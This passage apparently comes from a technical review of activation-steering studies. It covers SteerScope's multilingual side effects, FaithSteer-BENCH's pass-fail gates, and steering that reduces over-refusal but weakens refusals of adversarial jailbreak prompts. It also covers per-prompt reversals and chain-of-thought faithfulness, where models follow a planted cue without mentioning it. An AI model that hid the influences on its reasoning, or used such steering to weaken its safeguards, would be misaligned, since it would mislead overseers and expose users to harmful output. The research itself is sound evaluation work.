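The team thinks the concepts overlap with the abilities under test, so adding a little of a concept can also help the model answer exam questions. The reversal test supports this, but it covers only one benchmark and one model, and it doesn't identify what helps.

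Theory predicts that weak steering should do little harm. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) derives a benefit that grows in proportion to the length of the steering vector and a loss of helpfulness that grows with its square when the vector is short. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model has the same pattern. Neither account explains why scores would rise above those of the unsteered model, so a researcher can't assume that weak steering will improve anything.

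### Results at the selected strength

At the strength selected using the AxBench score, A-PSR raised the concept mark by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. The composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the eleven tests got worse by an average of 11% and 12% of their scales. Nine of those tests played no part in the selection, but the other two, relevance and fluency, are among the three marks that make up the AxBench score.

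Even those two marks didn't prevent a large loss of relevance in exchange for a higher concept mark. On a separate set of English prompts with the smaller model, A-PSR increased the concept mark by 1.312 and reduced relevance by 0.484. The tailored prompt increased the concept mark by 0.957 and reduced relevance by 0.111. A-PSR still had the larger gain in AxBench score, 0.947 against 0.844, despite losing more than four times as much relevance.

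A badly chosen prompt can raise the concept mark but reduce relevance as much as a badly chosen strength can. The fixed prompt told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. On the larger model, it raised the concept mark by 1.453, more than A-PSR's 1.410, but reduced relevance by 0.514, compared with 0.198 for A-PSR.

The selected strengths differed between the two models. DiffMean's rose from 0.8 on the smaller model to 1.2 on the larger, while that of S-PSR, the single-layer version of A-PSR, fell from 4 to 2.5. Which methods ranked as safest also depended on the side effect tested. The rankings were fairly similar across tests on the larger model and more mixed on the smaller one. But on the larger model, refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or even negatively with most other tests, so checking MMLU would reveal little about whether a method causes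 needless refusals.

The amount of training data also matters. The team chose each strength using edits built from 144 examples per concept, then kept it for edits built from only 24. On the smaller model, the average gain in AxBench score with 24 examples was 0.63 for A-PSR and 0.05 for FLAS, compared with 0.95 and 0.62 with all 144 in the English prompts described above. The two tests also use different concepts and decoding settings, but these probably explain only a small part of the drop, because the tailored prompt, which needs no training data, scored similarly in both tests (0.79 in one and 0.84 in the other).

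Nobody chose FLAS's strength again after reducing the data to 24 examples, so we can't tell whether the edit became worse or needed a different strength. The result therefore doesn't show that FLAS can't learn from so few examples.

### The same strength in other languages

For the language test, the team used 50 concepts, with 20 instructions per concept, each in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared the steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so if a model is worse at Korean even without steering, that doesn't count as a failure of steering. The next table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average of the other four languages.

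| Method | Strength | Gain in concept mark | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | – | 0.957 → 1.029 | 0.111 → 0.197 | 0.014 → 0.016 | 0.844 → 0.846 |
| A-PSR | 2 | 1.312 → 1.339 | 0.484 → 0.585 | 0.068 → 0.047 | 0.947 → 0.867 |
| S-PSR | 4 | 0.784 → 0.664 | 0.592 → 0.524 | 0.377 → 0.344 | 0.321 → 0.261 |
| HyperSteer | 1 | 0.793 → 0.800 | 0.343 → 0.721 | 0.156 → 0.446 | 0.584 → 0.335 |
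| DiffMean | 0.8 | 0.314 → 0.309 | 0.265 → 0.606 | 0.260 → 0.578 | 0.219 → 0.101 |
| FLAS | 2.5 | 1.061 → 0.465 | 0.671 → 0.572 | 0.146 → 0.281 | 0.615 → 0.262 |

At strength 0.8, DiffMean had almost exactly the same effect on the concept mark in the other languages as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. Measuring only the concept mark would have missed these larger losses. HyperSteer followed the same pattern. Of the 13 methods whose effect in English was large enough to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and nine lost more fluency.

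FLAS failed differently, as its gain in the concept mark fell by more than half while its loss of relevance shrank slightly. A lower strength might help DiffMean in Korean, where the concept still appears in the output and the problem is the damage. For FLAS, a lower strength would probably reduce a concept gain that is already too small. These are guesses because the team didn't test a range of strengths in the other languages. The table shows how much is lost by keeping the English setting, and a better setting may exist for each language.

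FLAS may also have started at a disadvantage. Jin and colleagues trained their best version on about 16,000 concepts, and they found that FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outperform prompting on concepts absent from training. SteerScope trained it on 500. On the smaller model, the selected strength of 2.5 was also above the range of 0.5 to 2 used in training. On the larger model, where the selected strength was 2, the concept gain fell much less, from 1.150 to 1.011. This is consistent with 2.5 being too far outside the training range, but the change of model could also explain the difference.

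GPT-4o-mini gave all the marks in the language test. SteerScope relies on an earlier check of this judge by Wu and colleagues, in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between the people. This is reasonable support for averages over many answers, but the check covered only one model and none of SteerScope's four other languages.

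The judge's instructions are incomplete here too, because they cover whether an answer is on topic and fluent but not whether it is in the user's language. A model that replied in fluent English to a Korean question could get full marks. This might have happened with the fixed prompt, which is in English and improved the larger model's fluency by 0.121 in the other languages. The composite side effect is less exposed to judging errors, because seven of its eleven tests use answer keys or automatic checks.

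### The retention ratio

To summarise how well a method transfers, SteerScope divides the average gain in AxBench score in the four other languages by the gain in English:

Retention = gain in other languages / gain in English

DiffMean on the smaller model keeps 0.101 / 0.219 = 46% of its gain, and FLAS keeps 0.262 / 0.615 = 43%. The two ratios are almost the same, even though one method kept its intended effect and the other lost more than half of it.

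The ratio becomes unstable when the English gain is small, because a small error in the denominator then changes the result a lot. The random control contains no information about the concept, yet it had an English gain of 0.027 on the larger model, which gives an idea of how large such errors might be. On that model, A-PSR's gain was 1.180 in English and 1.134 in other languages. If the measured English gain could be off by 0.03 in either direction, A-PSR's retention would move only between 0.94 and 0.99. LAT, which extracts its direction from differences between pairs of activations, had gains of 0.106 and 0.108, so the same error would move its retention between 0.80 and 1.42.

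SteerScope therefore reports retention only when the English gain is at least 0.1. This cut-off removes the worst cases, but the problem remains for gains near 0.1. LAT's gain is just large enough, and its retention is 1.02. PCA, another direction-finding method, falls just short with an English gain of 0.096. Its retention would have been 1.49, the highest of any method on that model, even though its loss of relevance more than tripled outside English.

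A high retention ratio also doesn't mean a high score. On the smaller model, the tailored prompt kept all of its English gain and A-PSR kept 92%, but A-PSR had the higher gain in the other languages, 0.867 against 0.846. On the larger model, a linear probe, which uses the weights of a simple classifier as its steering direction, had the highest retention. It kept 123% of its English gain, but that gain was only 0.212, about a fifth of the tailored prompt's.

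## One strength held fixed while the prompts change: FaithSteer-BENCH and over-refusal steering

After someone has chosen a strength, prompts can change in ways other than language. Users format their questions differently, developers add instructions, and some people write requests meant to get past a model's safety training. *FaithSteer-BENCH*, the stress test from March 2026, mainly measures whether an intervention's intended effect survives such changes. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) of the University of Maryland measured whether a related safeguard survives them.

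### Choosing one strength for every test

*FaithSteer-BENCH* uses multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours, such as refusal, hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each question has one option that matches the target behaviour and one that doesn't. The control score (APC) is the average probability the model gives to the matching option. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

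The rule for choosing a strength works as follows:

1. Set aside calibration questions from several data sets and keep them out of all later tests.
2. Fix the layer and the steering vector, then try every strength on a predefined list.
3. For each strength, compute the control score on each calibration set and take a fixed quantile of those scores.
4. Choose the strength with the highest quantile. If nearby strengths almost tie, prefer one whose neighbours also score well to one at an isolated peak.
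5. Keep that strength for every later test.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the scores fall, so the median is the 0.5 quantile. Suppose strength 1 scores 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 on three data sets, and strength 2 scores 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95. The median favours strength 2, by 0.80 to 0.72, but a quantile near the bottom favours strength 1, whose worst score is 0.70 rather than 0.55. A low quantile guards against choosing a strength that does very well on some data and badly on the rest. The benchmark's paper never gives the quantile, so readers can't tell how cautious the choices of strength were.

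The preference for stable regions is meant for methods whose scores go up and down as the strength rises. An isolated peak in the score may come from a few calibration questions that happen to suit that strength, and a small change in the prompts could then lower the score.

The team tested four ways of building a vector. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses a difference of means built from paired examples, and ITI uses a linear probe. PCA uses the direction along which the paired differences vary most, and TopPC is a variant of PCA based on deeper layers. For CAA, the team considered nine strengths between −2 and 2 and selected a strength of 1 for every model. For the other three methods, it considered 14 strengths between −2 and 24 and selected 20 for both Llama 2 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and 2 for Gemma-7B.

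Not all of these choices fit the rule. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, PCA at strength 20 scored lower than the unsteered model on seven of the eight behaviours, although strength 0 was also a candidate. The unsteered model's test scores are higher at every quantile, so the choice of quantile doesn't explain why 20 was selected. The calibration questions may have produced different results from the test questions, or the team may have chosen a value that suited most models.

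### Three gates

At its chosen strength, each method faces three pass-or-fail tests. Gates 1 and 2 use the original prompts, and gate 3 uses changed ones.

| Gate | What it measures | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Control score | At least 0.70 |
| | Gain in control score over the unsteered model | At least 0.15 |
| | Gain in accuracy over the unsteered model | At least 0.05 |
| | Variance of the gain between questions | At most 0.02 |
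| 2. Utility | Change in average accuracy on four general tests | No worse than −0.02 |
| 3. Robustness | Lowest retention under any change | At least 0.80 |

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model prefers the matching option. The variance requirement catches methods that help a lot on some questions and hurt on others. (The paper's formula for it describes the variance of right and wrong answers, but the unsteered model's listed variance of zero only makes sense for the variance of the gain.) The general tests cover reading comprehension, academic knowledge, elementary science and language understanding. Retention here is a ratio of whole scores, not of gains as in SteerScope:

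Retention = control score after the change / control score on the original prompts

The team set the thresholds by inspecting scores on separate development data and picking cut-offs that looked conservative. No combination of behaviour, method and model passed gate 1. The paper gives full verdicts only for CAA and ITI on refusal, where all eight combinations of method and model failed. But its other results contain 128 combinations, and none meets all four requirements. CAA came closest, on hallucination with Gemma-7B, where it met every requirement except the gain in control score, which was 0.14 instead of the required 0.15.

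On refusal, CAA passed gate 2 on all four models, while ITI failed it on all four and lost between 5 and 11 points of general accuracy. This difference may come from the doses used rather than the methods themselves. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both methods reached a control score of 0.77, but by the benchmark's own measurements, ITI at strength 20 moved the activations about 64 times as far as CAA at strength 1. A weaker ITI vector might have reached nearly the same control score with less loss of accuracy, but the calibration rule would not have favored it because it selects only for control score.

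### The intended effect under changed prompts

For gate 3, the team made six changes without choosing a new strength:

- **Role:** the prompt describes the questions as part of an official evaluation of steering vectors.
- **Standpoint:** the prompt tells the model always to take the side of humans and never to coordinate with other AI systems.
- **Template:** the options have the labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B.
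- **Translation:** the question is in Chinese instead of English.
- **Encoding:** the question is in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.
- **Less data:** the prompts stay the same, but the vector comes from only a tenth of the examples.

The table shows control scores for CAA on the hallucination questions.

| Model | Unsteered, original prompts | CAA, original prompts | Role | Standpoint | Template | Encoding |
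|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the score falls from 0.78 to 0.67 under the role change and to 0.72 under the template change, so retention is 86% and 92%. On Qwen2.5-7B, retention is 102% and 104%. The higher retention doesn't mean steering is more reliable on Qwen, because even a model that guessed at random on every prompt would have a retention of 100%. Before the prompts were changed, steering had raised Qwen's score only from 0.46 to 0.52.

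This weakness also affects gate 3. A method that starts at 0.625 or lower can fall to 0.5 and still keep at least 80% of its score, whereas one that starts at 0.78 and falls to 0.5 keeps only 64%. The only pass at gate 3, CAA on refusal with Gemma-7B, is an example. Its control score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 at worst, about what guessing would give, yet its retention was 83%.

Unlike SteerScope, *FaithSteer-BENCH* reports no unsteered scores for the changed prompts, so it can't separate the effect of the new prompt from a change in the effect of steering. For example, with CAA on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the refusal score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 under the role change. Steering may have had a larger effect, or the new text may have made the model more inclined to refuse even without steering.

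The fall from 0.78 on Llama-2-7B-Chat may also be due to a mistake in the paper. For this model, the hallucination results on the original prompts are all identical to those for a question set about accepting changes to the model's goals. One set was probably copied over the other. The hallucination results seem to be the wrong ones, because PCA's hallucination score is 0.36 on the original prompts but 0.70 when the vector comes from a tenth of the data. If so, the published figures don't show how far the CAA score really fell.

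The refusal results don't have this problem, and they cover all the changes.

| Model | Method | Original | Role | Standpoint | Template | Translation | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| | ITI | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| | ITI | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
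| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| | ITI | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| | ITI | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Building the vector from a tenth of the data (not shown in the table) hardly changed any of these scores. The role and template changes raised some scores and lowered others. The standpoint instruction lowered six of the eight scores, by up to 0.18, and translation into Chinese lowered seven.

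Encoding the questions lowered the scores most, but this is weak evidence about steering. All 16 scores for encoded questions, across refusal and hallucination, lie between 0.46 and 0.51. The most likely reason is that models of this size can't read an encoded question, in which case the unsteered models would also be guessing. Measurements of the activations fit this explanation. With ITI on Llama-2-13B-Chat, encoding the question slightly increased the shift that steering caused and made its direction more consistent from question to question, even though the control score fell from 0.75 to 0.49. The intervention was still affecting the model, but the model probably couldn't tell what each option meant.

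Without this one change, seven of the eight combinations in the refusal table would pass gate 3 instead of one. The benchmark's nearly universal failures at this gate therefore come mostly from a format that few users would choose. Passing wouldn't prove the combinations robust, though, given the problems with retention.

Small differences in the tables also deserve little weight, because accuracy on the refusal and hallucination questions moves in steps of 0.02, which suggests only about 50 test questions per behaviour. The models are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the newest of the four from 2024. The benchmark measures the probability of one of two options, so it can't show how steering would affect written answers, where some of Raj's frozen vectors pushed the behaviour the wrong way.

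### Over-refusal and three kinds of specificity

Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a request for help with making a realistic prop knife for a play. This is over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé used steering to reduce it, and then checked how specific the change was, meaning how far steering left everything else alone. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

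- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. They measured these with ordinary instructions, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- **Control specificity:** a closely related behaviour stays as it was. Here this is the refusal of harmful requests, tested on requests from the same source as the training examples.
- **Robust specificity:** the related behaviour also survives a change in the prompts. Here the same sort of harmful requests come inside adversarial prompts, which people have written to get models to ignore their safety training.

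("Control" here refers to something that steering should leave unchanged, while in the gates above it refers to the intended effect.)

The study covers instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Four of its five methods add a vector to the activations. These are the difference of means, the linear probe, a supervised steering vector trained directly on example answers, and ReFT-r1, which combines that kind of training with the probe's. The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, computes one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal. It removes the overlap from the over-refusal direction, then deletes what remains of that direction from the activations, so it has no additive strength to choose.

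Goyal and Daumé built each intervention from 256 training examples and chose its settings on 100 validation examples. They searched every layer, the last five token positions and strengths from 0.5 to 4, although the strength they list for the difference of means on Gemma is 5. The winning setting was the one with the largest value of

compliance with harmless requests − compliance with harmful requests

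where the harmless requests are ones that look harmful. If one strength gives 94% and 5%, it scores 89. A stronger push that gives 97% and 12% scores 85 and loses. This is a more careful rule than maximising the intended effect alone, because it subtracts points for a known side effect. But the rule didn't include adversarial prompts, so a strength could weaken the model's resistance to them without losing any points.

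In their main runs, Goyal and Daumé tried to protect justified refusals during training too. They added harmful requests paired with refusals to the positive examples, so that the vector would represent answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

### Safe on ordinary requests, weaker against adversarial ones

The next table shows each unsteered score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods. Safety is 1 minus a harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to detect harmful content.

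| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on ordinary harmful requests | Safety on adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
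| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04 for all five) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

Steering mostly passed the ordinary checks. Only the supervised vector on Qwen significantly reduced general abilities, cutting MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Safety on ordinary harmful requests fell significantly in four of the 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.07 to 0.10.

Safety on the adversarial versions fell in all 20. The largest drop, from 0.55 to 0.25, was with the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. (Goyal and Daumé describe the losses on this model as 35% to 55%, measured relative to the original 0.55.) The test combined each of 25 adversarial prompts with 100 harmful requests. The 2,500 test cases therefore cover only 25 distinct attacks, and other attacks might produce larger or smaller losses. Still, losses with every method on every model are hard to attribute to chance.

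The earlier logit-gap example offers a partial explanation. If we treat the safety scores of Llama 3.1 8B as probabilities of refusing, and steering adds 1 to the logit gap in favour of complying, the odds of complying grow by a factor of 2.7 on every prompt. Safety then falls from 0.97 to 0.92 on ordinary harmful requests, where the model strongly favours refusal, and from 0.55 to 0.31 on adversarial ones, where it is nearly undecided. The measured scores with the difference of means were 0.93 and 0.27. The same change in the logit gap can therefore seem almost harmless on a test the model passes easily and still greatly reduce safety on one where it was already struggling.

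This can't be the whole explanation, because on Gemma safety rose on ordinary harmful requests and fell on adversarial ones, which a uniform push towards complying wouldn't do. Goyal and Daumé point to a two-dimensional plot of the models' activations, in which adversarial versions of harmful requests lay closer to harmless requests than the ordinary versions did. A vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests may therefore also encourage it to answer adversarial ones. The plot leaves out most of the information in the activations, so it supports this idea but doesn't prove it.

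Adding refusals to the training examples helped surprisingly little. For the difference of means on Llama 3.1 8B, safety on adversarial prompts fell by 0.28 with or without them. For the supervised vector on the same model, the added refusals reduced the drop from 0.32 to 0.19, but they also undermined the intended effect. On a second, harder set of harmless requests, the vector went from raising compliance by 0.32 to lowering it by 0.21.

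### Trusting the wrong passage

A second experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen without a hostile user. Language models sometimes answer from memory even when a passage in the prompt contradicts it. Goyal and Daumé steered the same four models towards following the passage. The related ability they wanted to preserve was answering from memory when the prompt has no passage. To test robustness, they added passages on the topic but irrelevant to the answer, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball champions for a question about 1994.

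On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means raised accuracy on contradicting passages from 35% to 52%. Accuracy without a passage fell only from 49% to 48%. But with an irrelevant passage, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%, and it fell by between 10 and 25 points in all 20 combinations of method and model.

The training examples may explain this. Some included a passage that contradicted the model's memory and that the model should follow. Others had no passage, to preserve the model's ability to answer from memory. None included a passage that the model should ignore, so following every passage fitted the examples as well as following only the relevant ones. More calibration questions of the same two kinds wouldn't have revealed the difference.

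### A lost effect and a lost safeguard

*FaithSteer-BENCH* mainly found that the intended effect shrank, while Goyal and Daumé found that it held but a safeguard weakened. On their second set of harmless requests, steering increased compliance in 18 of the 20 combinations, often by more than on the set they had used for training. Someone who tested only whether over-refusal also fell on new requests would have called the intervention a success.

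The findings differ partly because the tests differ. *FaithSteer-BENCH* measured general abilities only on the original prompts, so it would have missed a safeguard that failed on the changed ones. Goyal and Daumé didn't check whether steering still reduces over-refusal after a change of language or format. SteerScope comes closer to covering both. It measured the concept and some side effects in other languages, but it tested safety only in English.

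Neither study shows whether a different strength would have worked better on the changed prompts, because both report results at only one setting per method. A lower strength might have kept most of the gain in compliance with a smaller loss in safety. On Gemma, the method with the smallest gain in compliance (0.09) also had the smallest loss on adversarial prompts (0.10), and the method with the largest gain (0.18) had a loss of 0.16. This pattern suggests a trade-off, but the figures come from different methods, not different strengths of one method. A next step would be to include adversarial prompts in the calibration set, though Goyal and Daumé warn that a strength tuned on known attacks may not hold against new ones.

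The researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy would also have to check that the model still agrees with users who are right. If she tested only on users who are wrong, a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. She would have to measure agreement with both right and wrong users, with steering on and off, on every family of prompts she expects. Without the unsteered runs, she might blame her vector for errors on questions that the model can't understand even without steering.

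## Steering vectors that work on average and fail or reverse on some prompts

Most of the results so far are averages over many prompts. An average can rise even when steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts, and a researcher who sees only the average can't tell how many. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to study this prompt by prompt. Its models are old now, but later work still relies on its measure and its questions.

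### Steerability

Tan and colleagues used questions with two options, one of which matches the target behaviour. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the matching option minus the logit of the other. This is the gap from the earlier two-token example, where each unit of strength added s to it. They ran the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit difference as a function of strength. Steerability is the slope of that line, which estimates s.

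A question with logit differences of −3.5, −2 and −0.5 at strengths −1, 0 and 1 has a steerability of 1.5. A question with logit differences of 1, 0 and −1 at the same strengths has a steerability of −1, which means the vector is moving the model away from the behaviour. Since every question gets the same strengths, the steerability of a data set is the mean of its questions' steerabilities. Four questions with steerabilities of 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore have the same overall steerability as four questions with a steerability of 1 each.

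A slope can also be misleading for a single question. If the logit difference rises up to strength 0.5 and then falls, the slope may be near zero even though steering at a low strength would have worked. And a steep slope may come mostly from the negative strengths, which doesn't help someone who wants more of the behaviour.

### How often single questions moved the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 data sets, most of them from a collection that a language model wrote to test other models. The topics include political and religious views, personality traits, the desire for power or money, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector from 40% of each data set, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

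Every behaviour had some questions with negative steerability. In several data sets, almost half the questions did.

A reversal rate near 50% could just mean that the vector has no particular effect, since a push unrelated to the behaviour should raise the logit difference about as often as it lowers it. But for some behaviours, such as a preference for short-term rewards, the steerabilities formed two separate clusters with few questions in between, and in some of these data sets one cluster lay below zero. A vector with no real effect would give a single cluster around zero, so in these data sets steering had real effects, in opposite directions on different questions.

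The behaviours that were easy to steer on Llama were mostly easy to steer on Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the data set. This leaves open whether a data set is hard to steer because of the behaviour itself or because its questions are badly written.

### Changed system and user prompts

Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For questions about whether the model thinks anyone is watching it, one instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" and another was its opposite. The instruction either replaced the system prompt, which is the developer's standing text at the start of a conversation, or came just before the user's question. In some tests, they built the vector under one instruction and applied it under the opposite one. They also rescaled the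 vectors to the same length.

Behaviours that were more steerable on the original prompts tended to be more steerable on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. These correlations compare only the order of the behaviours, so they would be just as high if every behaviour had lost half its effect. Average steerability did fall, especially on Qwen.

To measure the loss from using a vector in a new setting, they divided its steerability there by that of a vector built in the new setting. Vectors transferred less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, although the correlations were weak (−0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen). If the instructions changed only the starting gap, this pattern would not appear, so they probably change s as well. This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer the model on prompts where it behaves unusually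 badly, because vectors are less likely to transfer to those prompts.

### Seven ways to build the vector

One possible remedy is to build the vector from better prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of these multiple-choice data sets. They compared six variants with the usual method, which adds the matching or non-matching answer to the question and records the activation at the answer. Some variants started with an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in one set of prompts and discouraged it in the other, and some of these left out the answer. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it at strength 1 on 500 others, which were always in the same plain format.

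All seven types raised the average logit difference, and none clearly did best. With all of them, many questions moved the wrong way. Overall it was about a third, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% between data sets. (Here a reversal means a lower logit difference at strength 1 than at strength 0, so the count isn't quite the same as a count of negative slopes.)

The seven vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 (nearly unrelated) to 0.86. Yet they worked well on the same data sets and poorly on the same others. So if steering is unreliable for a behaviour, changing the prompts that produce the vector is unlikely to fix it, at least with similar ways of producing vectors.

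### Geometric warnings

Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predict a steering vector's reliability. Both use only the activations recorded while building the vector, so a researcher can check them before steering.

The first is directional agreement. Each training question gives a difference, the activation for the matching answer minus the activation for the non-matching one, and agreement is measured by the cosine similarity between that difference and the finished vector. If three questions give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (2, 0), the vector is their mean, (2.67, 0), and the cosines are 0.95, 0.95 and 1. If they instead give (3, 1), (−2, 2) and (1, −3), the mean is (0.67, 0), which points the same way, but the cosines are 0.95, −0.71 and 0.32. The second question's difference points away from the vector, which can't be detected from the vector's direction alone.

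The other measurement, separability, is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation of the two groups, with all the activations projected onto the line between the averages. The line is scaled so that the matching average is at 1 and the other is at −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, separability is 4, and for bell-shaped groups only about 2% of activations lie closer to the wrong average. If both are 2, separability is 1, and about 31% do.

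Data sets with high agreement or high separability had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The two measures are correlated, so they aren't independent evidence. In his thesis, Braun explains the pattern by saying that a single steering direction is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. If different questions need different directions, the average direction will be wrong for some of them. Tan and colleagues suggest that a data set might also mix several behaviours that the model represents separately, which would produce the same scattered differences.

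*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer and counts how often the right answer already ranks first. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted how well it could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. On Llama 8B, the right answer often ranked first for continents, and steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77. When the concept was whether a number is odd or even, the right answer almost never ranked first, and steering changed the target's probability by less than 0.01.

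Billa got these correlations only after making the tasks very similar to one another. Across a more varied set of tasks, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. The tasks also all had single-token answers, and sycophancy is not a single-token behavior.

A bigger limitation is that all three measures can warn that steering a behaviour will be unreliable, but they don't identify the prompts on which the effect will reverse. High agreement among the training questions also doesn't guarantee that steering will work on a type of prompt that wasn't among them.

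### Faithfulness vectors

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts a vector is used on can matter more than the prompts it came from. The prompts in the study contain a cue towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such a cue without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The study counts the reasoning as faithful if it mentions the cue.

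Nguyen and colleagues built vectors from reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't, scaled them to length 1, and added them at strength 5. Steering had little effect overall on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B. The table gives the results for Gemma-3 12B. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Questions | Cue | Started mentioning it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change (points) |
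|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Professor's opinion | 29% | 3% | +26 |
| BBH | Professor's opinion | 13% | 3% | +10 |
| GPQA | Professor's opinion | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| GPQA | Hidden metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| GPQA | Hint about the grader | 15% | 15% | +1 |
| GPQA | Unethical insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |

The net changes come from unrounded figures. When the cue was the professor's opinion, steering made the model start mentioning it on a similar share of MMLU and GPQA questions. The net results differ greatly, mostly because of the GPQA questions on which the model stopped mentioning the cue. The first column of percentages alone would make the results on the two datasets look almost equally good.

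The average gain on GPQA came mostly from answers that hadn't followed the professor's cue, where mentioning it is of little use. The share of all reasoning that mentioned the cue rose from 55% to 62%, but among answers that had followed the cue, the share that failed to mention it fell only from 39% to 37%. On MMLU, that share fell from 31% to 5%.

To test transfer, Nguyen and colleagues applied each vector to the other cues and data sets. A vector's effect in a new setting correlated weakly with its effect in the setting it came from (0.11 across cues and 0.22 across data sets) and strongly with the effect of a vector built for the new setting (0.87 and 0.97). On Qwen, vectors from MMLU and BBH had no useful effect on their own data sets but increased mentions on GPQA.

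The high correlations are partly an artefact, because the two effects in each comparison use the same questions and the same unsteered run. If that run happened to contain few mentions, both effects would look large. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across data sets. They attribute the rest of the drop to the smaller samples. This is plausible, but the result for cues remains rather uncertain. The result for data sets is firmer, though it comes from only 18 transfers, and one very steerable combination (Gemma-3 12B on MMLU) probably raises the correlation a lot.

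Each vector was also applied at its own layer, which makes it hard to say why MMLU gained more than GPQA. The layer is less likely to explain the transfer results, because the effect depended on the questions and the layer was fixed for each vector.

In the same study, vectors from two other construction methods were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors and worked about as well, which is evidence against a single general direction for faithfulness that any data set would reveal. Tripling the strength also changed little, with gains on MMLU of 28, 26 and 28 points at strengths 2.5, 5 and 7.5. If neither direction nor strength matters much, many kinds of disturbance might make the model mention the cue. Adding a random vector of the same length would test this. Whatever the mechanism, a vector's good result in the setting where it was built was a poor predictor of its effect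 in other settings.

### Whether more strength rescues resistant prompts

If a prompt doesn't respond, the sign of s determines whether a higher strength can work. The table gives the probability of the target answer for two prompts, both with a starting gap of −2 and a temperature of 1.

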